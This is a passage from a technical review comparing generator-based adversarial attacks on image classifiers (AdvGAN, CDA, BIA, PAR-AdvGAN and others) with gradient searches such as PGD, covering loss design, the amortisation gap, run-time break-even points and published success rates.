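$$x' = \text{clip}\left(\min(x + \varepsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \varepsilon))\right)$$

where the outer clip keeps pixel values in the valid range. Because clipping happens before the classifier sees the picture, the training loss reflects the attack that the generator will actually carry out. It also has a side effect. A pixel outside the limit has a gradient of zero, since a small move leaves the clipped value unchanged. Training can still shift such pixels indirectly, because the same generator weights also produce pixels inside the limit.

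A clipped generator can be tested at any budget without retraining. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP with budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 and found that the choice changed its success rate at a test budget of 16/255 by about 25 percentage points. Training budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 worked best at every test budget they tried. They had expected the best training budget to match the test budget and could not explain the result. A comparison with gradient search should state both budgets, because a poorly chosen training budget can account for a large gap in success rates.

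### Losses on labels and losses on features

With no realism or size term left, the fooling loss alone determines what the generator learns. GAP's untargeted version minimises −log H, where H is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the altered picture. The extra logarithm changes how much each picture contributes to the gradient. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient at the correct label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. A picture with p = 0.9 contributes 0.10, while one with p = 0.01, on which the classifier is already fooled, contributes 0.99. The logarithm divides these figures by H, giving 0.95 and 0.21, so the picture that does not yet fool the classifier contributes more. The imbalance under plain cross-entropy matters for a generator because all the pictures update the same weights. It hardly matters in PGD, because every picture has its own search and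 the sign step ignores the gradient's length.

CDA uses a relativistic loss, which compares the classifier's logits before and after the attack. If a stands for the logits of the original picture and a′ for those of the altered one, training maximises

$$L_{rel} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

For example, an attack on a classifier with three labels might change the logits from 8, 2 and 1 to 5, 4 and 1, where the first label is correct. The classifier still gives the correct label a probability of 0.72, so plain cross-entropy gives a gradient of only 0.28 in size at the correct logit. The relativistic loss uses the changes in the logits, −3, 2 and 0, and gives a gradient of 0.99. Its advantage is greatest at the start of training, when the altered picture barely differs from the original. With a thousand labels and all changes near zero, the relativistic gradient is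 about 0.999 however confident the classifier is, whereas plain cross-entropy would give 0.01 at a confidence of 99%.

Naseer and colleagues trained one generator with each loss on paintings, with a frozen ResNet-152 as the classifier. On four other networks, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16. To show that the loss produces larger gradients, they used an iterative gradient attack on 100 pictures. The loss can therefore be used without a generator, and a comparison that gives it only to the generator mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the attack type.

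Later attacks replace the classifier's output with its features, the numbers that a middle layer computes on the way to a label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, argue that a loss on the last layer may overfit to the labels and pictures on which the substitute learned, while middle layers extract more general features that other networks may share. Their attack, BIA, trains the generator to minimise the cosine similarity between the features before and after the attack:

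$$\min_\theta \ \cos\left(f^L(x'),\ f^L(x)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the generator's weights and f^L for the output of layer L. If a layer had two features, changing them from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would lower the similarity from 1 to 0. Changing them to (6, 8) would leave it at 1, because the similarity depends only on their direction. The loss doesn't use labels, so the same generator can attack classifiers of birds, cars or aircraft whose labels aren't in ImageNet.

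BIA has two optional additions. One randomly varies the brightness and contrast of the training pictures to imitate other datasets. The other averages the layer's feature maps into a single map and uses it to give more weight to the regions with the strongest responses, usually the main object.

Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also trains a generator to disrupt middle-layer features. The attack is known as LTP or GAPF. Zhao and colleagues, who call it GAPF, trained generators with all four losses on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, using pictures those networks had classified correctly. The table gives untargeted success rates.

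| Attack | Loss acts on | DenseNet-121, 8/255 | Inception-v3, 8/255 | DenseNet-121, 16/255 | Inception-v3, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Label probabilities | 39.4% | 32.0% | 82.1% | 65.1% |
| CDA | Change in logits | 45.4% | 34.4% | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| BIA | Features | 72.3% | 41.6% | 97.1% | 88.2% |
| GAPF (LTP) | Features | 93.5% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that feature losses outperform output losses. The figures support this at 8/255, but at 16/255 CDA beats BIA on both networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that BIA trails GAPF because it averages feature maps and loses detail.

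The result of a targeted attack must resemble a particular class, so pushing features away from the original is not enough. The generator in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* learns to match the feature distribution of 1,300 pictures of the target class. One part of its loss compares the perturbed pictures as a whole with the target pictures, and another compares which pictures lie close to one another. The method doesn't use the pictures' individual labels.

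A generator can also be trained against several frozen classifiers at once, using a weighted sum of their losses. Poursaeed and colleagues trained one against VGG-16 and VGG-19 to produce a universal perturbation. Compared with training on VGG-16 alone, the fooling rate fell from 93.9% to 90.5% on VGG-16 but rose from 52.2% to 54.1% on ResNet-152, which was not used in training.

### Gradient attacks inside the training loop

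*AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps AdvGAN's discriminator, which separates real pictures from altered ones, and adds a second output that predicts the correct class. During training, the discriminator learns to correctly classify adversarial pictures from both the generator and a separate attacker, presumably a gradient search such as PGD.

The generator never copies the attacker's pictures. They affect it only through the discriminator, which becomes a second classifier for it to fool. Its training maximises

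$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_f(t \mid x')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_D(t \mid x')\right] - L_S$$

where P_f and P_D are the probabilities that the target classifier and the discriminator give to the chosen label t, and L_S measures how well the discriminator separates real pictures from altered ones. Because the discriminator has gone through a form of adversarial training, weak changes that fool only an ordinary classifier should earn less credit.

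AI-GAN also takes the target label as an input, so one generator covers every label, whereas AdvGAN needs a new generator for each. Bai and colleagues say the attacker strengthens the generator and stabilises training, but they report no version trained without it. AI-GAN's success rates are close to AdvGAN's, and the two designs also differ in other ways, such as pretraining the first half of the generator, so it is unknown how much the gradient attacks contribute.

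### Repeated passes in PAR-AdvGAN

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, blame some of AdvGAN's weakness on its single pass. Simply running AdvGAN again on its own output doesn't help much, because the generator treats the altered picture as a new original and adds another full-sized change. PAR-AdvGAN's generator instead receives both the current picture and the original, x₀:

$$x_t = \text{clip}\left(x_{t-1} + G(x_{t-1}, x_0)\right)$$

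Two penalties control how much the generator alters a picture, one on the length of each new change and one on the total distance from x₀. The generator makes ten passes per picture in training, so it learns from partly altered pictures as well as clean ones. In the tests, it made one, two or three passes.

PAR-AdvGAN's formula resembles PGD's, with the generator's output in place of the gradient step. The important difference is that PGD corrects its direction with each new gradient, while PAR-AdvGAN's generator receives the updated image after each pass but not the classifier's response to it. Any correction therefore has to come from patterns learned in training.

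Zhang and colleagues trained the generator on Inception-v3 and tested it on seven other networks. The table shows the mean success rates. The average change, which the paper calls the perturbation rate, appears to be the mean change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | ε | Average change | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN, 1 pass | 16/255 | 8.3 | 55.6% |
| PAR-AdvGAN, 2 passes | 16/255 | 9.3 | 66.5% |
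| PAR-AdvGAN, 3 passes | 16/255 | 10.0 | 72.8% |
| AdvGAN | 10/255 | 8.4 | 31.0% |
| AdvGAN | 14/255 | 9.9 | 58.0% |
| AdvGAN | 18/255 | 10.3 | 63.8% |

Extra passes raised the success rate, but they also used more of the perturbation budget, so iteration doesn't explain the whole gain. The comparison with AdvGAN matches the average change to the pictures, not ε, the most any pixel can change. In the pairing with the largest gap, 55.6% against 31.0%, PAR-AdvGAN could change any pixel by 16 levels and AdvGAN by 10. The fairest evidence for the new design is that three passes beat AdvGAN at ε = 18/255 while changing the pictures less on both measures. But with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the substitute, AdvGAN reached 73.7% at ε = 28/255, while PAR-AdvGAN's best result was 57.2% at 20/255.

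### Signs of a badly trained generator

A generator can collapse to one pattern, adding nearly the same change to every picture. Poursaeed and colleagues saw theirs converge to simple patterns that changed the prediction for most pictures, although the patterns also contained some features of the input. In an extreme case, reported by Zhao and colleagues, the target network labelled almost all of CDA's pictures "harp". CDA was still among the strongest attacks they tested, so the success rate alone won't reveal a collapse. Better signs are a few labels that dominate the wrong answers and changes that look alike across pictures. A direct check is to add the change made for one picture to another. If the attack works just as well, the generator is ignoring its input and will probably miss pictures that need a change of their own. According to *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with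 Generative Models* (2017), Mopuri and colleagues added a diversity term to their generator's loss so that it wouldn't produce only a few effective patterns.

Violations of the size limit are easier to detect. Measuring the largest pixel change in every final image reveals them, while an acceptable average can hide large ones. If the success rate falls sharply after clipping, the generator was relying on changes beyond the limit. Clipping during training or raising β should reduce the problem.

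A generator that overfits its training pictures has a higher success rate on them than on new ones. Overfitting seems to be a minor problem for untargeted attacks with plenty of training data. Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on about 80,000 paintings, and its fooling rate against VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs was 99.6%, almost the same as after training on ImageNet. This may not hold for smaller datasets or targeted attacks.

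A generator can also overfit to the classifier used in training. In the same work, longer training made attacks more successful on other ordinary networks but less successful on adversarially trained ones. Naseer and colleagues therefore trained for ten epochs (full passes through the data) against ordinary networks and stopped earlier against adversarially trained ones. They could not have detected this overfitting from a falling training loss, so the experimenter needs to check success during training on a network like the intended target.

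## Why a gap is expected, and when it should close

No attack can fool a classifier on a picture that has no harmful change within the budget. Call the share of pictures with at least one harmful change S\*. This is the best possible success rate, and it limits gradient searches and generators alike. The training loss has a similar limit. For any generator G that respects the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[L(f(x+G(x)), y)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

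The right-hand side uses the best change δ for each picture separately. On the left, one set of weights has to produce every change, so the two sides are equal only if the generator finds a best change for every picture.

A gradient search also falls below the limit if it takes too few steps, starts from poor points or follows masked gradients. If S_P is the search's success rate and S_G the generator's, the gap between them is

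$$S_P - S_G = (S^* - S_G) - (S^* - S_P)$$

The first bracket is the amortisation gap, the loss from using one trained network instead of optimising separately for each picture. The second is the search's shortfall. The measured gap is the difference between the two, so it can be positive or negative. In this invented example, the best possible success rate is 60%.

| Attack | Success rate | Shortfall from 60% | Lead over the generator |
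|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 50% | 10 points | −4 points |
| Generator | 54% | 6 points | |
| Long search | 59% | 1 point | +5 points |

The generator beats the short search but loses to the longer one, so a paper that ran only the short search could report, with correct figures, that generators are stronger.

S\* cancels out of the formula, so the measured gap does not reveal the amortisation gap. Researchers seldom know S\*, but successful attacks give a lower bound on it. Here the long search shows that at least 59% of the pictures are vulnerable, so the generator falls at least five points short. If the generator's successes include pictures that the long search missed, amounting to 1% of the total, the bound rises to 60% and the shortfall is at least six points.

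### Where the generator loses success

The six-point gap between the generator and gradient search can come from limited capacity, imperfect training and unseen pictures. Suppose gradient search succeeds on 60% of new pictures. The best weights for the generator's architecture would succeed on 57% of the training pictures, but training finds weights that succeed on 55% of them, and on only 54% of new pictures. If the training pictures and the new ones are equally vulnerable, limited capacity accounts for three points of the gap, imperfect training for two and unseen pictures for one.

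Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, studied how large a network must be to imitate an ideal attack. Under certain smoothness conditions, they showed that the ideal change varies smoothly from picture to picture, except where it jumps. A large enough network can then approximate it with an error of order

$$N^{-\omega/d}$$

where N measures the network's size, ω the smoothness of the ideal attack and d the number of dimensions along which the pictures really vary. With ω = 1, halving this error takes a network 4 times as large if d is 2, and about a million times as large if d is 20. The formula is an upper bound, so real generators may need far less, but it shows why success on simple data may not carry over to photographs.

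The guarantee excludes a small set of pictures near the jumps. For one picture of a cat, the best attack might push the classifier towards "dog", and for a slightly different one, towards "deer". PGD can take a different direction for each picture, but a generator's output changes continuously with its input. Somewhere between the two pictures, the generator must therefore produce a mixture of both changes, which may cause neither error.

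The ideal attack in this theory also may not be the strongest one possible. Haldar and Song check only the conditions for a local maximum of the loss, and a higher maximum may exist elsewhere in the ball. Their result therefore suggests that a large network can imitate a very thorough gradient search, but it doesn't show that the network can reach S\*.

An attack network can miss further successes because training usually raises the average loss, while the comparison counts wrong answers. With two labels, an answer becomes wrong when the loss passes 0.69. Raising one picture's loss from 3 to 6 adds more to the average than raising another's from 0.5 to 0.8, but only the second change produces a new error. Haldar and Song mention this difference in discussing their tests on two-dimensional toy data, where PGD stopped as soon as a point was misclassified but the attack network learned from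 the loss alone. The network caused fewer errors than PGD on two of the datasets, circles and streaks, and about as many on a third.

The generator falls further short of gradient search on pictures it wasn't trained on. More training data should reduce this extra shortfall, though perhaps slowly. In Haldar and Song's analysis, the shortfall in loss from learning from n examples shrinks at a rate close to n^(−2/(2+r)), where r is at least d/ω. Halving it takes 4 times as many examples if r is 2, and about 2,000 times as many if r is 20.

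### Measurements from variational autoencoders

The term "amortisation gap" comes from research on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which generate pictures from a short list of hidden numbers. Training a VAE requires estimating, for each real picture, a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. An encoder network normally predicts this distribution in one pass, but an optimiser can also fit it to each picture separately.

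Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, did both and split the total error into two parts. The approximation gap is the error that remains after separate fitting because the permitted distributions are too simple. The amortisation gap is the extra error from using the encoder. The table gives their results in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, for the simpler of two kinds of distribution. The last column is calculated from the others.

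| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, each colour value rounded to 0 or 1 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

In a fair comparison of attacks, the search and the generator choose changes from the same ball, so the approximation gap has no counterpart. The amortisation gap does have one, and that gap grew sharply as the images became more varied. These figures can't be used to predict a difference in success rates, but they suggest that a generator tested only on MNIST will look closer to the ideal than one tested on photographs.

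The encoder's limited capacity explained part of the gap. Increasing each hidden layer from 200 to 500 units cut the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. In another MNIST experiment, an encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.22 nats. But these figures all come from training pictures, and Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder could overfit and do worse on unseen ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity for this reason. A larger attack generator may likewise do worse on new pictures even if it does better on its training pictures.

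### A direct measurement on classifiers

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, came close to isolating the amortisation gap for attacks. Their attack learns a probability distribution over harmful changes and draws a change from it. One version optimises the distribution separately for each picture, in 20 steps, and another trains a generator to output the distribution in a single pass. Both maximise the same objective, which is the classification loss plus a small reward for varied changes. The table shows classifier accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

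| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.81% | 86.91% |
| FGSM | 12.05% | 58.30% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00% | 50.03% |
| Separate optimisation for each picture | 0.00% | 49.97% |
| Generator | 9.24% | 50.46% |

On the undefended network, the separate optimisation fooled the classifier on every picture, which is the best possible result. The generator fell 9.24 points short of that and did only slightly better than FGSM. On the adversarially trained network, the generator trailed the separate optimisation by only 0.49 points, but this understates its shortfall. Using the most successful of several attacks on each picture lowered accuracy to 48.26%, so the generator was at least 2.2 points short of the best possible result.

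Dong and colleagues suspect that the generator has too little capacity to learn a suitable distribution for every picture. It also received more information than most generators do: the picture, plus the classifier's gradient at both the original picture and the FGSM version. The gradients were included because earlier work had found that generators given only the picture could perform poorly. The generator therefore needed full access to the classifier for every attack, and without those gradients it might have fallen further behind.

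### When the two attacks should match

A generator can match a good search if both have success rates near 100%. Any change that causes an error counts as a success, so the generator doesn't need to find the best change for each picture. A larger budget helps because it usually allows more changes that cause errors. But Dong and colleagues' undefended network shows that a classifier can be easy to fool with PGD and still hard to fool with a generator. For the generator to match the search, most pictures must have a large enough region of error-causing changes for an approximate answer to fall inside it.

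The rates can also be close on a robust classifier if most pictures are either easy or almost impossible to attack. One team estimated that only about 10% of the pictures in the 2021 attack contest fell in between, so a generator that fooled the classifier on all the easy ones could trail the best search by only about ten percentage points. This may partly explain the small gap on the adversarially trained network. Another possible reason is that such networks tend to have smoother loss surfaces, so the two gradients given to the generator may have contained most of the information needed for the attack.

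The gap also closes when the gradient search is weak. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) describes a VAE whose encoder handled 1,024 pictures in 0.4 milliseconds, while separate optimisation from scratch took 8 seconds to reach the same quality. An optimiser stopped well before 8 seconds would presumably have done worse than the encoder. Amos also suggests that a trained network may do well on problems where gradient search does poorly, because it can use information from other examples. This could apply to classifiers whose gradients mislead PGD on individual pictures.

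Restarts don't always improve a weak search. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites evidence that random starting points can give nearly identical classifier outputs, so repeated runs find similar attacks. One remedy uses the first few steps to push the logits in a random direction before maximising the loss. Dong and colleagues also found that PGD's adversarial versions of a picture clustered, with an average Euclidean distance of 1.56 between them, against 1.95 for samples from their separately optimised distributions. The more varied attack was only slightly more successful than PGD, so variety alone does not guarantee a higher success rate.

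Finally, the argument for a gap is weaker when the goal is not a high loss on the known classifier. In a transfer attack, gradient search may reach a higher loss on the substitute than a generator does by exploiting details that the target does not share. A generator has to find changes that work across many pictures, which might lead it to features that several networks use. Its amortisation gap on the substitute would then not predict its success on the target.

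### Starting a search from the generator's output

An attacker with full access can use a finished generator's picture as the starting point for a few PGD steps, which is called warm-starting. Amos calls a model "fully amortised" if it predicts the answer without evaluating the objective, and "semi-amortised" if it evaluates the objective while predicting, usually by taking optimisation steps. Warm-starting is simpler than training a semi-amortised model.

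In warm-starting, the generator is trained to produce a high classifier loss with its own output. In a semi-amortised attack, it is trained to produce a high loss after the gradient steps, so it may learn to output a weaker attack that PGD can improve quickly. This training takes more compute, because computing the exact gradient means backpropagating through every PGD step, which involves second derivatives of the classifier's loss. In VAE research that Amos cites, training through the optimisation steps gave better results than adding them after training.

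Running PGD from the generator's image can't lower the success rate if the attack keeps the best image it has found, including the generator's own. The combination can still succeed less often than PGD started from random points, because the generator may start the search near a poor local maximum. A careful attacker would therefore include some random restarts.

Learned help for a gradient attack has produced measurable gains, though mostly in other settings:

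- *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) uses a generator to choose the starting point for one FGSM step during adversarial training. The generator receives the picture and the sign of its gradient. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 4% higher than after training with two-step PGD. This is evidence of a better defence and only indirect evidence of a stronger attack.
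- *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) replaces PGD's fixed update rule with a small recurrent network. On VGG-16 classifiers trained with four different defences, it reached a higher loss than hand-designed attacks within 10 steps. With 40 steps, its performance was comparable to that of PGD with 100. The network chooses each step, so this is semi-amortised and doesn't show the value of a generator's starting point.

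An experiment to measure how much the generator helps an attacker would run PGD from the generator's output and from random points, with the same number of gradient computations for each. The gradient computations used to train the generator would count separately.

The two attacks can also run in sequence. If a generator fools the classifier on 540 of 1,000 pictures, the attacker needs to run the long search only on the other 460. This finds every success that either attack would have found alone and cuts the search time by 54%. A short PGD run, which needs no training, could replace the generator if it fooled the classifier on a similar number of pictures.

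### Run times

AdvGAN's speed advantage depends heavily on which search it is compared with. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN took under 0.01 seconds, while optimising each picture separately took hours. But FGSM took only 0.06 seconds for the same number of pictures. AdvGAN's time excludes training.

Zhang and colleagues published newer figures in 2025 from experiments on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada graphics card. In the table, MI-FGSM is an iterative gradient attack that adds momentum from earlier steps.

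| Attack | Inception-v3, pictures per second | Inception-ResNet-v2, pictures per second |
|---|---|---|
| PAR-AdvGAN | 335.5 | 332.8 |
| FGSM | 176.5 | 76.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.7 | 16.4 |
| PGD | 5.5 | 2.1 |

PAR-AdvGAN ran at almost the same speed on both networks because a trained generator doesn't need to run the classifier, while the gradient attacks slowed down on the larger network. PAR-AdvGAN was 61 times as fast as PGD on Inception-v3 but only 1.9 times as fast as FGSM.

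Much of PGD's speed disadvantage probably comes from the number of steps it takes. If each step takes as long as one FGSM attack, the speeds on Inception-v3 imply about 32 steps for PGD and about four for MI-FGSM. Batch size and software also affect speed. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports a December 2025 test in which ten-step PGD took 21.3 seconds on ResNet-34, in batches of 50. If that run covered 1,000 images, a common test size, PGD processed about 47 images per second.

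### When training pays for itself

Let T be the time needed to train the generator, t_G its time per picture and t_P the search's time per picture. The generator becomes cheaper overall once the number of attacked pictures exceeds

$$N = \frac{T}{t_P - t_G}$$

Zhang and colleagues trained PAR-AdvGAN for 60 epochs, but we can't calculate T from the number of epochs alone. The table below shows the break-even points, assuming one hour of training and their Inception-v3 speeds. The last row also assumes that each PGD step takes as long as FGSM.

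| Search replaced | Time per picture | Break-even number of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.006 s | 1.3 million |
| MI-FGSM | 0.023 s | 176,000 |
| PGD as timed | 0.18 s | 20,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of five starts | 2.8 s | 1,300 |

Ten hours of training would multiply every figure in the last column by ten.

Counting gradients gives a rough estimate of compute that doesn't depend on the hardware. Training a generator for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes at least 3 million gradient computations through the classifier. With the same number, ten-step PGD could attack 300,000 pictures, and PGD with 500 steps in total per picture could attack 6,000. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so training a generator for a single evaluation would take more gradients than ten-step PGD but could take fewer than 500-step PGD. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to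 run and update the generator.

These break-even figures compare only time, but a 500-step search will often succeed on more pictures. The fairer baseline is the shortest search that matches the generator's success rate. In the invented example, that search would reach 54%, between the short search's 50% and the long search's 59%. If a generator never reaches the required success rate, its speed can't compensate for that unless the attacker also runs a search on the pictures it missed.

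AdvGAN needs a separate generator for each target label, so covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes takes ten training runs. If the owner retrains the classifier, the attacker may have to repeat them.

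## Comparing success rates with full access to the model

On undefended classifiers, published success rates for attack generators are mostly between 95 and 99%, and good gradient searches reach about 100%. The gap can be larger on adversarially trained classifiers, but the results are mixed. AdvGAN did about as well as a thorough search on an MNIST network, while the generators in a CIFAR-10 experiment did much worse than even FGSM.

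### Undefended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues attacked three MNIST networks with AdvGAN at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. They used each network's gradients to train the generator, but not to generate attacks afterwards. Bai and colleagues later tested AI-GAN on four of these five architectures at the same budgets. Both papers focus on targeted attacks, and the AI-GAN figures are averages over ten target labels.

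| Network | Clean accuracy (AdvGAN tests) | AdvGAN success rate | AI-GAN success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.14% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 97.1% | not tested |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% | 95.39% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 95.84% |

The table above uses the AdvGAN paper's own CIFAR-10 figures for AdvGAN, which are 94.7% for ResNet-32 and 99.3% for Wide ResNet-34. On these figures, AI-GAN leads by 0.7 percentage points on ResNet-32 and trails by 3.5 on Wide ResNet-34. Bai and colleagues print AdvGAN's two figures the other way round.

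Success rates also varied widely between target labels, which the averages don't show. On Wide ResNet-34, AI-GAN's success rate ranged from 88.9% for the hardest label to 98.9% for the easiest. That 10-point gap is larger than any difference between the two generators. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AI-GAN's average was 87.8%.

AdvGAN's best result came from larger pictures. Xiao and colleagues took 100 pictures from an ImageNet-compatible contest set, chose a random wrong label for each, and limited the change to 0.01. AdvGAN made Inception-v3 output the chosen label every time. The paper doesn't state whether the generator had trained on the same 100 pictures. If it had, the result would not be evidence of how well the attack works on new ones.

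Neither paper reports a gradient search's success rate on the same undefended networks, so these experiments don't measure any gap between GAN-based attacks and gradient search. The closest comparison is AutoAttack, which succeeded every time at 8/255 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard. But that was a different network, and AutoAttack had the easier task of causing any wrong answer.

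*A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) directly compares untargeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 91.59% clean accuracy. At 8/256, ten-step PGD cut the network's accuracy to 1.32%, and the best generator cut it to 6.08%. On images the network originally classified correctly, the success rates were therefore about 98.6% for PGD and 93.4% for the generator, a gap of 5.2 points. FGSM's success rate was only 37.4%.

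### A wider gap on point clouds

The gap can be larger for three-dimensional data, even without a defence. A point cloud is a set of points that describes an object's shape, such as the output of a car's laser scanner. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three point-cloud classifiers. The table shows untargeted success rates for LG-GAN, a GAN-based attack, and for the best of three Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attacks, which each measured the size of the change differently. The last two columns show the success rates when a filter removed outlying points before classification.

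| Classifier | C&W | LG-GAN | C&W, after filter | LG-GAN, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100% | 99.22% | 15.80% | 67.25% |
| DGCNN | 100% | 86.08% | 3.13% | 50.17% |
| PointConv | 100% | 78.04% | 19.16% | 63.88% |

The paper describes the generative attacks' success rates as slightly lower than those of the gradient attacks. For LG-GAN, that is true only on PointNet. It trailed by 14 percentage points on DGCNN and 22 on PointConv. Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes, because the experimenters chose the settings that gave each attack its highest success rate and did not set a common limit on the size of the changes.

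The filter put LG-GAN ahead, but this doesn't make it the stronger attack against a filtered classifier. The C&W attacks search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just after the answer becomes wrong, and removing a few points can undo them. The searches also didn't account for the filter. An attacker who knew about it could include it in the search or require a larger margin.

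### Why results near the ceiling cannot rank attacks

When almost every picture has many harmful changes within the budget, a mediocre attack and an excellent one both succeed on nearly all of them. The differences that remain are small enough to come from chance. If an attack with a true success rate p runs on n pictures, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 98% success rate on 10,000 test pictures has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so chance could easily produce AI-GAN's 0.2-point lead over AdvGAN on MNIST model C. Training adds more variation, because two generators with the same design but different random starting weights will not succeed on exactly the same pictures. Neither paper reports repeated training runs. The uncertainty is greater for the 100 ImageNet pictures, where a generator with a true success rate of 97% would have about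 a 5% chance of succeeding on all 100.

Success rates near 100% can also make a substantial difference look minor. Wang and Yu describe their best generator as close to PGD in strength on the undefended network, but PGD failed on 1.4% of the pictures it attacked and the generator on 6.6%, more than four times as many. That difference matters when testing whether a classifier is safe, though an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts could ignore it.

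The same problem arises in comparisons of classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all classifiers without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, so it used a weaker attack to distinguish them. A comparison of two attacks needs a task that is harder for both. The experimenter can lower ε until gradient search succeeds on about half the pictures, or choose a classifier that resists attack.

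### The MNIST challenge

The best-known test of AdvGAN on a resistant classifier is the MNIST attack challenge set up by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They trained a network against an iterative attack at ε = 0.3 and kept its weights secret, but released the architecture, the training code and a second adversarially trained network. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers measured the secret network's accuracy on them. After this first contest closed in October 2017, the organisers released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access, which accepted entries until May 2022.

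AdvGAN is not on the full-access leaderboard, so its result comes from the AdvGAN paper, which used the public network. The table converts both sets of accuracies to success rates, assuming that each network had the 98.8% clean accuracy reported for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. For AdvGAN, this gives 1 − 88.93/98.8, or 10.0%.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
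| Public | FGSM | 95.23% | 3.6% |
| Public | PGD | 93.66% | 5.2% |
| Public | Carlini-Wagner | 91.69% | 7.2% |
| Public | AdvGAN | 88.93% | 10.0% |
| Once secret | FGSM | 96.36% | 2.5% |
| Once secret | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% | 6.4% |
| Once secret | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | 9.3% |
| Once secret | Best entry, 2021 | 88.00% | 10.9% |

On the public network, AdvGAN's success rate was almost twice PGD's, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps or restarts for PGD. On the leaderboard, fifty restarts fooled the once-secret network on 290 more pictures than a single run, which raised the success rate by 2.9 points. A similar gain for PGD on the public network would remove about 60% of AdvGAN's lead.

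*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) helps explain why restarts were so useful. Its method calculates the exact size of the smallest change to an MNIST picture that causes an error, so it can identify vulnerable pictures that PGD misses. PGD from a single random start usually missed pictures whose smallest harmful change was close to ε. For these pictures, the region of harmful changes within ε is presumably small, so a single search can easily miss it. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 probably leaves many such pictures.

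The two networks may not be equally hard to fool. FGSM gives a rough check because it has no step size or restarts to vary. With the cross-entropy loss, it left the public network 1.1 points less accurate than the once-secret one. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the difference was 0.1 points (96.29% for the public network and 96.40% for the once-secret one). If AdvGAN's result shifted by a similar amount, it would have left the once-secret network with an accuracy of 89.0 to 90.1%, a success rate of 8.8 to 9.9%. PGD with 50 restarts had a success rate of 9.3%, which is within that range.

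AdvGAN probably came close to matching a thorough PGD search and fell one or two points short of the best attack known. The adjustment is crude because a network that is easier to fool with FGSM may not be easier to fool with AdvGAN by the same amount. Even without the adjustment, AdvGAN's 88.93% would rank below twelve entries on the full-access leaderboard, which range from 88.00% to 88.85%. One of them, Square Attack, reached 88.25% without using gradients.

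### AdvGAN's first place without access to the network

AdvGAN won the first contest, in which the weights were still secret. It cut the network's accuracy to 92.76%, and the runner-up, PGD run against three independently trained copies of the network, cut it to 93.54%, a difference of 78 pictures out of 10,000. The success rates were about 6.1% and 5.3%. Xiao and colleagues do not describe how they trained the generator for this entry, so it is unclear whether the two attackers started from equally good substitute models. The contest also listed only eight attacks, four of which were the organisers' own reference entries.

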